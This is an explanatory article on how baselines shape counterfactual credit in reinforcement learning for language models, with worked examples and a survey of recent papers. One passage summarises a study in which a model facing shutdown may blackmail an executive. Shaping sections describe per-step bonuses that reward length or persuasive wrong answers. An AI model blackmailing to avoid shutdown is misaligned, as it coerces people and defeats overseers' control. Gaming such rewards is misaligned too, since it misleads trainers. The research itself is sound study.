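# How the choice of baseline changes counterfactual credit in generated text

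## What counterfactual credit is and why it needs a reference

Counterfactual credit measures how much one piece of a generated text contributed to the score of the whole. The piece can be a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence, a step of reasoning or a full turn in a conversation. Its credit is the score of the text with the piece, minus the score the text would have had otherwise. Developers use counterfactual credit in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on its own scored answers to make high-scoring writing more likely. Researchers who study how models reason also use it to find which sentences an answer depended on.

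Counterfactual credit compares the result of a piece of text with what would have happened otherwise, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what "otherwise" means. The piece could be removed, replaced with a more ordinary sentence, or generated again by the model. The alternative chosen for the comparison is called the reference (many papers say baseline), and the same sentence can be helpful relative to one reference and harmful relative to another.

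The general question of which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result goes back at least to Marvin Minsky in 1961. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli and colleagues (2023) found that most studies share an intuition about credit but quantify it differently, and that many never define the term.

### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it to the text so far, until it stops. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a reinforcement learning decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and everything generated so far. The action is the next token, and it changes the state only by extending the prefix. Every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score of the finished text.

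That score usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second model that gives a whole response a numerical score. It is typically trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A verifier is a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. A verifier's reward is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

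The language model in training is the policy, written π(a | h): the probability that it writes the piece a after the prefix h. If R is the final reward, the continuation value of a prefix is the average reward when the policy goes on writing from there:

V(h) = E[R | h]

Here E stands for an average over everything the policy might write. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer, V(h) is simply the chance of success from h. Let Q(h, a) be the same average after the model has added the piece a. The advantage of a is then

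A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

which is how much better or worse the prospects are with this piece than with whatever the policy writes on average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps value functions and reward models apart: a reward model scores a whole answer, while a value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point.

Training changes the model's parameters θ in small steps:

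Δθ ∝ A(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of piece a after h. The basic policy-gradient update multiplies this gradient by the advantage, which sets the sign and size of the step, so a piece becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Much of the difference between training methods is in how they estimate the advantage.

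Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method, estimates each token's credit crudely. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, a verifier scores them, and every token in a response gets that response's score minus the group average as its advantage. If three of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.375, so each token of a correct response gets 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.375. GRPO then rescales these values by the spread of the group's scores. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) object in *Beyond Uniform Credit* that the filler phrase "Let me think" receives the same update as the calculation that determines the answer.

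Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that uniform credit works because tokens found in both right and wrong responses receive opposite pushes, which largely cancel, while more of the push survives on tokens peculiar to the right ones. They found that nearly half of all tokens moved against the sign of their own response's advantage. Uniform credit can therefore sort tokens to some extent, but this depends on having many comparable responses in a batch and becomes less reliable as texts get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering set-up in which a model took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Under uniform credit, one bad tool call on the third turn of such a task draws the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

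Many recent papers try to do better. Zhang screened 92 records from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and kept 69 papers. Of these, 56 propose a way of assigning credit (21 for reasoning, 31 for agents or a mixture, and 4 for several agents working together), and the other 13 contribute something closely related. The search was not a systematic review, and Zhang expects that it missed some recent preprints.

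### Credit is a difference

For a piece a after a prefix h, counterfactual credit is

C(h, a) = Q(h, a) − average reward under the reference

This formula has no value until someone chooses the reference. Using Q(h, a) alone, the plain average reward after the piece, still compares that average with a reward of zero, and zero may have no particular meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual training loss for a reward model, which depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss. A score of 3 could therefore belong to an excellent response or a poor one, and telling which requires a second score for comparison.

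A verifier's zero means failure, but a step after which the model succeeds 70% of the time may have helped or hurt, depending on the chance of success before it. Cheng and colleagues similarly write that a single token is an action taken in some state and has no "context-free value by itself". Pignatelli and colleagues note that the advantage, too, measures an action only relative to the other possible actions.

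*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions by searching and reading, and calls credit "a comparison rather than a verdict". Suppose that either of two search queries would find the passage needed to answer a question. Each query has zero credit when compared with the other, but may have a large credit when compared with not searching at all. A single number cannot express both that the model needed to search and that it did not need that particular query.

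Zhang includes the same requirement in a formal definition of credit as the expected difference in reward between the actual piece and a piece drawn from a declared reference distribution, with both branches starting from the same state. The definition also fixes what continues the text afterwards, for how long, and how the result is scored. Changing any of these changes the quantity, even if the papers still call it credit.

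For text, both branches can start from nearly the same state because one can give the model the same prefix again. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on this. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that a prefix gives slightly different token probabilities when the model reads it back in than when it first wrote it, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on how it batches and splits the sequence. This adds noise to the measurement but does not change the definition of credit.

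### One step, several credits

Suppose the policy is about to write the next step after some prefix in a mathematics problem. It writes step A with probability 0.6, step B with probability 0.3, and step C with probability 0.1. It goes on to reach a correct answer 90% of the time after A, 70% after B, and 10% after C. If it has to answer immediately, without writing another step, it is correct 50% of the time.

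The model happens to write B. The continuation value of the prefix is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.76

and the credit of each step under four references is as follows.

| Reference | Success under the reference | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty: the answer at once | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| The most likely step, A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
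| Expected continuation | 0.76 | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| One sample from the policy | 0.90, 0.70 or 0.10 | 0, +0.20 or +0.80 | −0.20, 0 or +0.60 | −0.80, −0.60 or 0 |

Step B is worth +0.20 compared with answering at once, −0.20 compared with what the model usually writes here, and −0.06 compared with the average of everything the model might write. All three figures are correct because each uses a different reference. The advantage is defined using the last one, the average.

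In the first three rows, A's credit is always 0.20 higher than B's, and B's is always 0.60 higher than C's. The references in these rows are prefix-only, meaning they depend on the prefix and not on which step the model took. Switching between them therefore shifts all three credits by the same amount, which moves the zero point but preserves the ranking. Whether this shift matters for training depends on whether the reference stays prefix-only.

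The row for a single sample looks erratic. Here the policy writes a second step from the same prefix, independently of the first, and the two compete. B loses to A by 0.20 in 60% of draws, ties with itself in 30% and beats C by 0.60 in 10%. The average is

0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.60 = −0.06

which is the advantage again. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, prove that this holds in general: for a fixed continuation policy, the average difference in reward between an action and a reference action drawn from the same policy equals the action's advantage. A single sample is therefore a noisy reading of the expected continuation.

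Cheng and colleagues compare the chosen token only with the other tokens the policy might have written. The result is the advantage divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token. For B that gives −0.06 / 0.7, or about −0.09. For A it gives 0.14 / 0.4 = +0.35, so A's lead over B more than doubles, from 0.20 to about 0.44. The reference now depends on which token the model chose, and the multiplier is largest for likely tokens. A token with probability 0.99 has its advantage multiplied by 100.

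In practice nobody knows the success rates in advance, so Cheng and colleagues estimated them by having the model finish the text 256 times with the token included and 256 times from the prefix alone. For step B, where the true difference is −0.06, that many trials would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.04, leaving even the sign in some doubt.

Similar reversals occur in real training data. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares ways of assigning credit to the same 8,000 recorded trajectories, eight for each of 1,000 target images, in a task with a first attempt and a corrective second stage. Crediting the correction for its improvement over the first attempt, instead of its absolute score, flipped the sign of the advantage in 37.2% of trajectories and changed which trajectory came out best in 74.5% of the groups. Judging the first attempt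 by the downstream result, instead of its own, flipped the sign in 21.4% of cases, although this changes which outcome counts rather than the form of the comparison.

### What deleting a step leaves behind

The empty reference is the hardest of the four to define for generated text, though it seems the simplest. One can black out part of a photograph and leave the other pixels unchanged, but when a model writes text from left to right, everything after a given passage depends on that passage.

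If we delete step B and let the model continue, it generates a new step in B's place: A six times in ten, B again three times in ten, and C once. On average, these continuations have a 0.76 chance of success. Subtracting this average from B's chance of success compares B with the expected continuation and gives a credit of −0.06. Someone who meant to compare B with no step at all should have reported +0.20.

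One way to keep the reference empty is to make the model answer immediately, so that it can't write something else in place of the missing step. This is how the example got 0.50. But the model in the example can keep reasoning after B, while without B it must answer at once, so the +0.20 includes the benefit of all the reasoning that follows B. To credit the step only with what it adds by itself, one could force an answer both just before and just after it.

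Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried this second version alongside resampling, on 20 solutions that a reasoning model had written to ten hard mathematics problems. For the forced version they interrupted the model at each sentence, made it state a final answer, repeated this 100 times, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted from before the sentence to after it. For the resampled version they let the model write on 100 times from the point just before the sentence, and kept the runs in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. (That filter does for sentences roughly what Cheng and colleagues do for tokens when they leave out the chosen one.)

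Sentences that carry out calculations mattered most under forced answers, while sentences that make a plan, or express doubt and turn back, mattered most under resampling. Bogdan and colleagues' explanation is that an earlier plan may already have settled which calculation comes next. If so, the model will redo a calculation that is removed, and resampling will show little effect. Forcing the answer can instead understate the importance of earlier sentences. If the solution needs a late sentence that the model reliably reaches, every answer forced before that sentence is poor, so the earlier sentences that led to it look useless.

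The other way to keep the gap empty is to hold the later text fixed. Khandoga and colleagues replace a span of reasoning with padding of the same length, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much the probability of the final answer falls. The model writes nothing, so it can't add a new step. But the later text already contains the results of the deleted span. If step B works out that a length is 12 and the next line begins "since the length is 12", deleting B may barely lower the answer's probability. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this as a negative result: with one step removed and the rest of the chain intact, models could still recover the correct answer from the other steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) left out steps one at a time and found that no more than 8.9% of them were necessary for any model and dataset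 tested.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps have an advantage close to zero, but this is a different finding from the deletion test's result. A near-zero advantage means that the model would have done about as well with whatever else it was likely to write at that point. A step may seem dispensable under the deletion test only because later lines contain its result. A routine calculation can therefore be essential to the solution and still score near zero on both tests, if the model would otherwise have redone it and later lines repeat it.

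In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that after a sentence is deleted, the model often writes its content again later, so a resampled text may differ at the point of deletion and still contain the idea. They therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer came back, and counted the attempts. They tested this on a scenario in which a model facing shutdown may blackmail an executive. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and their complete absence hardly changed the decision. Ordinary resampling had given all types of sentence about the same importance, but sentences that form a plan were more important than the others when the comparison kept only texts with none of the deleted content.

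## When the reference changes the update and when it changes only the noise

In the example with steps A, B and C, switching from one prefix-only reference to another changed all three credits by the same amount. Adding the same number to every credit does not change the expected update, so on average training treats B the same way under both references, even though its credit was +0.20 against an immediate answer and −0.20 against the most likely step.

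### Why a prefix-only reference cancels out

Training multiplies each credit by the gradient ∇ log π(a | h), known as the score function. Let the reference be a number b(h) that depends only on the prefix. Subtracting it from every credit changes the expected update by −b(h) times the average score function, and that average is zero:

E[∇ log π(a | h)] = Σ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σ ∇π(a | h) = ∇ Σ π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

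The sums run over everything the policy could write after h. The second equality holds because the gradient of log x is the gradient of x divided by x, and the last holds because probabilities always add up to 1. No update can make every option more likely, so a bonus shared by all of them adds zero to the expected update.

The example confirms this. A language model computes its probabilities from logits, which are raw scores, one for each option. Raising B's logit makes B more likely at the expense of A and C. The gradient for B's logit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the policy writes B and −0.3 when it writes anything else. With the immediate answer as the reference (0.50), the expected push on B's logit has three parts:

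- from A: 0.6 × 0.40 × (−0.3) = −0.072
- from B: 0.3 × 0.20 × 0.7 = +0.042
- from C: 0.1 × (−0.40) × (−0.3) = +0.012

They add up to −0.018. B gains whenever the model writes it, but the model writes A twice as often and with twice the credit, and B loses each time A gains. With the most likely step as the reference (0.90), the parts are 0, −0.042 and +0.024. With the expected continuation (0.76), they are about −0.025, −0.013 and +0.020. Both sets also add up to −0.018. In general, the expected push on a step's logit is the step's probability times its advantage, here 0.3 × (−0.06).

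### The reference with the least noise

Training updates on a few sampled responses rather than on this average, and the reference does affect how far such an update is from the average. The mean squared credit is a rough measure of this noise. The mean squared length of the update is a better one because it also accounts for the gradient that multiplies each credit. The table gives both for the example, treating the success rates as known and counting only the gradient for the three logits.

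| Reference | Expected push on B's logit | Mean squared credit | Mean squared length of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | −0.018 | 0.634 | 0.254 |
| Immediate answer (0.50) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 0.055 |
| Variance-minimising (0.62) | −0.018 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Expected continuation (0.76) | −0.018 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| Most likely step (0.90) | −0.018 | 0.076 | 0.091 |

Using no reference at all is by far the noisiest choice. The expected continuation has the smallest mean squared credit, as it must, since no number is closer to a set of values in mean square than their average. It does not give the quietest update, though. Unlikely steps have longer gradients: the squared lengths are 0.26 for A, 0.86 for B and 1.26 for C. An error in C's credit therefore disturbs the update more than an equal error in A's, and the best reference leans towards C's low success rate. The standard formula weights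 each reward by the squared length of its gradient:

b* = E[R ‖∇ log π‖²] / E[‖∇ log π‖²]

which gives 0.62.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this formula to long generated texts. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. At each token position, the reference is a weighted average of the group's rewards. Each response's weight is the total squared gradient of its tokens so far. Suppose two right responses, with reward 1, each have a weight of 10 at some position, and two wrong ones, with reward 0, each have a weight of 30 because the model was less sure of their words. The plain average is 0.5, but the weighted average is 20/80 = 0.25, so a token at that position gets +0.75 in a right response and −0.25 in a wrong one.

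Computing the true gradient for every token would require a separate backward pass through the network for each one. Li and colleagues replace its squared length with 1 − 2p + Σp², where p is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (This formula gave the values 0.26, 0.86 and 1.26 above.) The model has already computed these probabilities, so the weights take almost no extra computation.

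The derivation assumes, as approximations, that gradients at different positions point in similar directions, that their length at the output is proportional to their length throughout the network, and that responses to the same prompt will accumulate about the same amount of squared gradient over their remaining tokens. The last assumption fits poorly with the paper's data, in which the ranking of responses by accumulated gradient changes between token 100 and token 600 and again by token 1,000. Each response also contributes to its own reference, which introduces a bias of order 1/N for a group of N responses. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible, but in a group of four, a response supplies roughly a quarter of its own reference.

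In the experiments, the method kept training stable where others failed. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it on mathematics problems scored 37.29% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, against 31.35% with GRPO's group average, and 30.31% against 25.31% on AIME 2025. On the easier MATH500 set, it scored 93.43% against 90.50%, and another weighted baseline came within 0.12 points of the best score. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could also write and run code over several turns, it scored 41.46% on AIME 2024 with the method, compared with 27.60% for GRPO and 37.91% for SimpleTIR, which discards invalid trajectories.

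These are the best scores each method reached during training. Most competing methods collapsed within about 100 steps in the tool-using setting. Much of the gain therefore came from being able to keep learning, and a reference that in theory affects only the noise can determine whether training collapses. The weighted reference also worked about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, which cut token use by 66% without tools and 68% with them.

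### Equal noise, different learning

Two references can give the same expected update and the same variance but still lead to different results. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the reference, so two references equally far above and below the one that minimizes variance have the same variance. The paper compared references 0.5 above and 0.5 below that one, with 15 runs each. Every run with the higher reference ended at the best option, while some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the option worth 0.7.

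The reference matters because it affects whether the policy repeats the option it has just tried. Under a low reference, most credits are positive, so trying an option makes it more likely, whatever its quality. The policy then tries it again and reinforces it further. Under a high reference, most credits are negative, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat what it has just done, which slows learning but makes it harder to get stuck. In the example, one sample of B raises B's probability under the 0.50 reference and lowers it under the 0.90 reference. The two references give the same update only on average over many samples, and by then an unlucky run may have stopped sampling A.

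In a simpler test with two options worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the reference to −1, so that both options always earned positive credit. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs got stuck on the option worth 0. They also constructed a three-option problem in which training with the variance-minimising reference can lead to a poor policy, while training with a noisier reference is certain to reach the best one.

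The proofs of convergence failure are for the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps on unlikely options. Similar behaviour appeared with ordinary policy gradients and in small multi-step tasks, but none of this work involved language models. The zero-mean proof covers the expected effect of one update from the current policy, but not where a long series of noisy updates will end, because each update changes what the policy samples next.

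### References that depend on the step

The proof fails if the reference depends on the piece being scored. Subtracting b(h, a) changes the expected update by −E[b(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h)], and b cannot be taken outside the average because it varies with a.

This can happen by accident, because comparing B only with steps that differ from it seems a natural way to measure what B contributed. Cheng and colleagues did this with tokens, and Bogdan and colleagues did it with resampled sentences. The credit is then the advantage divided by 1 − p, where p is the step's probability. In the example, this gives credits of +0.35 for A, −0.086 for B and −0.733 for C, and the expected pushes change as follows.

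| Step | Push under any prefix-only reference | Push when comparing only with other steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.084 | +0.143 |
| B | −0.018 | −0.059 |
| C | −0.066 | −0.084 |

The push on B more than triples while the push on C grows by about a quarter, so the update changes direction as well as size. Changing the reference can even reverse the sign of a push. If B led to a correct answer 80% of the time instead of 70%, it would be slightly better than the policy's average of 0.79 and should get a push of +0.003. Comparing it only with other steps gives about −0.02, because A's inflated credit lowers the push on B.

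Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know which sentences mattered and did not train on the results, and the filtered comparison is still a reasonable measurement for that purpose. A trainer who wants to use such credits can multiply them by 1 − p, which restores the advantage, or keep the duplicates. The problem comes from excluding samples because they mean the same thing as the original step. Leaving a response out of its own group's average is harmless because the others are independent samples. References that draw on later text are suspect for a related reason, because that text depends on the step. Some rewards based on Shapley values have this problem.

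Meng and colleagues give an extreme case. A policy chooses between a good action with a reward of 1 and a bad action with a reward of 0, and takes the good one with probability p. The correct gradient for the policy's logit is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is one half. If the reference equals the reward of whichever action the policy took, the credit is always zero, and the policy never learns to prefer the good action.

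There is a way to use an action-dependent reference without bias, which is to add back what the subtraction removed. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, write the corrected update as

(A − b(h, a)) ∇ log π(a | h) + ∇E[b(h, a)]

where A is an estimate of the advantage. In the two-action case the average reference is p, so the added term is the gradient of p, which is exactly the missing p(1 − p). The correction needs an average over every possible action, however. That is manageable for a few options, or even for a vocabulary of tokens, but not for all the sentences a model might write.

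Several research groups had used such corrected references to train simulated robots and reported large gains, which they attributed to lower variance. Tucker and colleagues split the variance into three parts, which come from the choice of action, chance events afterwards, and the limited number of situations sampled. Only the first depends on the reference. They measured these parts on standard simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, and found that a learned action-dependent reference reduced the variance no more than an ordinary one. They also read the code for three of the earlier methods and found that small implementation choices had biased the updates and produced the reported gains.

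The A/B/C example also shows that an action-dependent reference may help only a little. When a verifier scores each response 0 or 1, the mean squared credit under the expected continuation is about 0.182. Of this, 0.056 comes from which step the policy wrote and 0.126 from chance in how the solution is finished. Even a perfect action-dependent reference could remove only the 0.056.

### A training method built around a prefix-only reference

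Meng and colleagues designed PCCC-RL to keep the reference prefix-only when the comparison involves real tool calls. Their agent answers questions by searching, reading passages, checking claims and submitting an answer with its supporting evidence. The final score is 1 only if the answer is correct and the evidence is complete. To assign credit to a decision, the method restores the tools to their state just before it and runs two branches, one with the action the agent took and one with an alternative. The same frozen copy of the policy finishes both branches, and the credit is the difference between their scores. The method draws the alternative from a separate distribution that depends only on the question, the passages seen so far and the list of legal actions, not on the chosen action or either branch's score.

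Running two branches for every decision is expensive, so a small predictor assigns each decision a provisional credit d, and the method checks only a random subset. A decision selected with probability q receives

d + (D − d) / q

where D is the observed difference between the branches, and a decision that was not selected keeps d. Suppose the predictor gives +0.1, the method checks one such decision in four, and the true difference is always 1. Three times out of four the credit is 0.1, and the fourth time it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. The average is 1, so the predictor's error disappears in expectation but the individual credits become much noisier. In practice, the top 1% of decisions carried about 26% of the total weight in an update.

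Meng and colleagues tested the credits in an artificial environment with 2,000 decision points, small enough to enumerate every future. The predictor alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.116, which the corrections reduced to 0.067. Checking decisions uniformly at random gave slightly more accurate credits (0.065) than concentrating on those where an error would affect the update most. But the concentrated checks gave a more accurate gradient, which is what training uses, with 7% less squared error.

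Leaving out the corrections further reduced the squared error of a single batch's gradient, from 0.068 to 0.056, because the credits were less noisy, though biased. But in full training on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, the uncorrected version scored lower, at 35.12% compared with 36.82% for the corrected one. A likely reason is that bias accumulates over many updates, while noise averages out.

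The same experiments directly tested an action-dependent reference. Using it in place of the prefix-only reference lowered joint exact match on MuSiQue (the share of questions with both a correct answer and complete evidence) from 36.82% to 35.32%, each averaged over eight training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation between runs was about 1.2 points, so the gap is roughly two and a half standard errors. The paper does not specify how the substituted reference depended on the action, so the result supports the general warning but does not measure the effect of the 1/(1 − p) factor.

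The full PCCC-RL method beat a method with the same access to replayed branches by 3.86 points on MuSiQue and 4.19 on HotpotQA, a similar set of questions, but only over many updates. After one update from the same starting model and identical records, the two methods differed by 0.36 points on MuSiQue and 0.12 on HotpotQA, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. With the largest computing budget tested on MuSiQue, the version with uniform checks beat the main method, 39.47% to 36.81%, although results at that budget varied widely between runs.

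### Keeping only the positive credits

A trainer may reinforce only the steps that score above the reference and ignore the rest, for instance by fine-tuning only on the successes. This replaces every negative credit with zero. Even a prefix-only reference then affects the expected update, because it determines which credits are set to zero.

Previously, all three references gave a push of −0.018 on B. With the immediate answer as the reference, A keeps a credit of +0.40, B keeps +0.20 and C gets zero, and the push on B becomes −0.030. With the expected continuation as the reference, only A keeps a positive credit, +0.14, and the push on B is −0.025. With the most likely step as the reference, no step scores above zero, so the model learns nothing.

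The update also loses information about how bad the rejected steps were. With the expected continuation as the reference, the correct pushes on B and C are −0.018 and −0.066. C should fall much faster because it leads to a correct answer only 10% of the time. Without the negative credits, both steps fall only because A rises, each in proportion to its own probability. The pushes on B and C become −0.025 and −0.008, so training suppresses B about three times as hard as C, even though B is a much better step.

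Discarding negative credits also turns noise in the reference into bias. A single sample from the policy has the same average as the expected continuation, so the two references give the same expected push when the trainer keeps all credits. If the trainer discards negative credits, B still earns +0.60 whenever the sampled competitor is C, but its losses to A no longer balance this gain. The expected push on B is then about −0.013 instead of −0.025. Averaging several samples before discarding negatives gives a different result from discarding negatives and then averaging.

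The results of Chung and colleagues suggest another problem with discarding negative credits. High references kept their policies from settling too early by producing those credits, so a trainer who discards them loses that protection. If the reference is high enough to make every credit negative, the trainer has nothing left to learn from.

### Paying credit as an extra reward

So far, credit has replaced the final reward in the update. A trainer can also add it to the reward as a bonus for good steps, which changes what the policy is trained to maximise. Suppose a model's chance of success is 0.9, it writes something confused that lowers the chance to 0.3, and it then repairs the mistake and returns to 0.9. A bonus for every improvement adds 0.6 to the reward for the repair. Unless the trainer also subtracts 0.6 for the confusion, a model that makes and repairs a mistake gets more reward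 than one that writes a clean solution. Ten such repairs add 6 to the reward, while a correct answer adds only 1.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote their account of an early attempt in which the program earned a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and learned to ride in circles.

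Penalizing losses is not always enough. Suppose every prefix in a solution has a 0.9 chance of success, and an immediate answer at any of those points would have a 0.5 chance. Each new step then has a credit of +0.40 against the immediate answer, even if it adds nothing, and twenty such steps earn twice the bonus of ten. The reference depends only on the prefix, so it would have been harmless as a baseline in the update. But adding the credit as an extra reward rewards the model for length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories and delay the ending. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it may still change which trajectory is best.

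The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The trainer chooses a potential Φ, a number that expresses how promising each state is. For text, the state is the prefix. Moving from prefix h to the longer prefix h′ earns

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where γ is the discount factor, by which later rewards count for less (with γ = 1 they count in full). Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. They also proved that no other form guarantees this without further knowledge of the task.

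With γ = 1, the potential of each intermediate prefix is added when the model reaches it and subtracted when the model leaves, so the bonuses for a whole response sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is the chance of success, set to zero at the end, a clean solution that starts from 0.9 receives −0.9 in total. The muddled solution receives −0.6, +0.6 and −0.9, which also sum to −0.9, so the detour does not change the total.

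For episodes of finite length, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires only that the potential be zero at the end. If a learned potential were still 0.8 after a persuasive but wrong answer, the model would keep that 0.8 as a reward for being persuasive.

Potential-based shaping is closely linked to the zero-mean proof. From any prefix h onwards, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ(h), so the total reward still to come is R − Φ(h), which is the final reward minus a prefix-only reference. The expected update is therefore the same as with the final reward alone, and a good potential helps by reducing the noise. Wiewiora proved a similar result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For methods that learn a table of action values, receiving the shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting from values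 that already include the potential.

The advantage itself has this form. In text, adding a piece to a prefix produces a longer prefix, so Q(h, a) is the continuation value of the new prefix, and the advantage is the change in value from one prefix to the next. If a trainer adds every advantage, positive or negative, to the reward, the additions sum to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, which does not change the ranking of responses. Credits measured against other references may change the ranking. When Meng and colleagues used the PCCC-RL credit as an extra reward as well as in the advantage, joint exact match on MuSiQue fell from 36.82% to 35.85%.

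*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes how a potential based on continuation value would behave for formal proofs. The potential rises with each valid step, drops at the first error and stays flat afterward, so only the step that broke the proof is penalized. The true continuation value is unavailable in practice, so the paper treats this potential as a model of a good signal and does not claim the guarantee.

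Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it may. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on how much text remains to be written, recommends a fixed one, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential and the policy learn together. These positions seem compatible, because the bonuses cancel as long as the amount subtracted for leaving a prefix equals the amount added for reaching it. A trainer that scores each whole response with a single version of the potential can therefore safely update it between batches.

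The guarantee also depends on adding up the bonuses to the end of the text. Many methods save computation by crediting each step only with the immediate change in an estimated value. Tucker and colleagues note that shortening the sum this way biases the update unless the estimate is exact. An estimator that overrates confident wording would then reward a model for each confident sentence, because the later correction would count against whatever the model wrote next.

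## The baseline problem in integrated gradients and Shapley values

Researchers in feature attribution have argued about baselines since at least 2017. Feature attribution explains a neural network's prediction by dividing the model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, two of its best-known methods, both compare the actual input with inputs from which some features are absent, so someone must decide what an absent feature looks like before either method can produce a number.

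### A path from the baseline to the input

Let F be a model with a single output, such as the probability that a photograph shows an elephant. The gradient of F measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, so it fails as a measure of the feature's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

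Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a route instead. The user chooses a baseline input x′, and the method follows the straight line from x′ to the actual input x. A fraction α of the way along, the point on the line is x′ + α(x − x′). The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

which is the feature's distance from the baseline times its average gradient along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in output. For a real network, a program usually averages the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

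The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Users can compare the sum with this difference to check that they have taken enough points. The total also depends on the baseline. If a photograph scores 0.95, the pixel attributions sum to 0.90 with a baseline that scores 0.05, but to only 0.45 with a baseline that scores 0.50.

A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. For F = 2x₁ + x₂, the input (5, 8) gives an output of 18.

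| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +10 | +8 | 18 |
| (3, 3) | +4 | +5 | 9 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | +8 | 8 |
| (8, 8) | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but x₁ is the larger contributor in the first row and the smaller in the second. Its attribution is zero when its value equals the baseline and negative when the baseline is higher.

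Replacing one prefix-only reference with another changed the credits of steps A, B and C by the same amount, but here each attribution changes by its feature's weight times the change in that feature's baseline value. This is because A, B and C were alternatives for one place in a text, whereas x₁ and x₂ are two parts of one input. A ranking of the sentences within a single response is therefore much more sensitive to the choice of baseline than a ranking of the sentences the model could have written at one point.

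### Attempts to find a neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to almost the whole score. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that a classifier gives it a zero score for "elephant", but attributions measured from that baseline would partly reflect the altered microscope. For images they suggest plain black; noise would also work, but black tends to show edges more cleanly.

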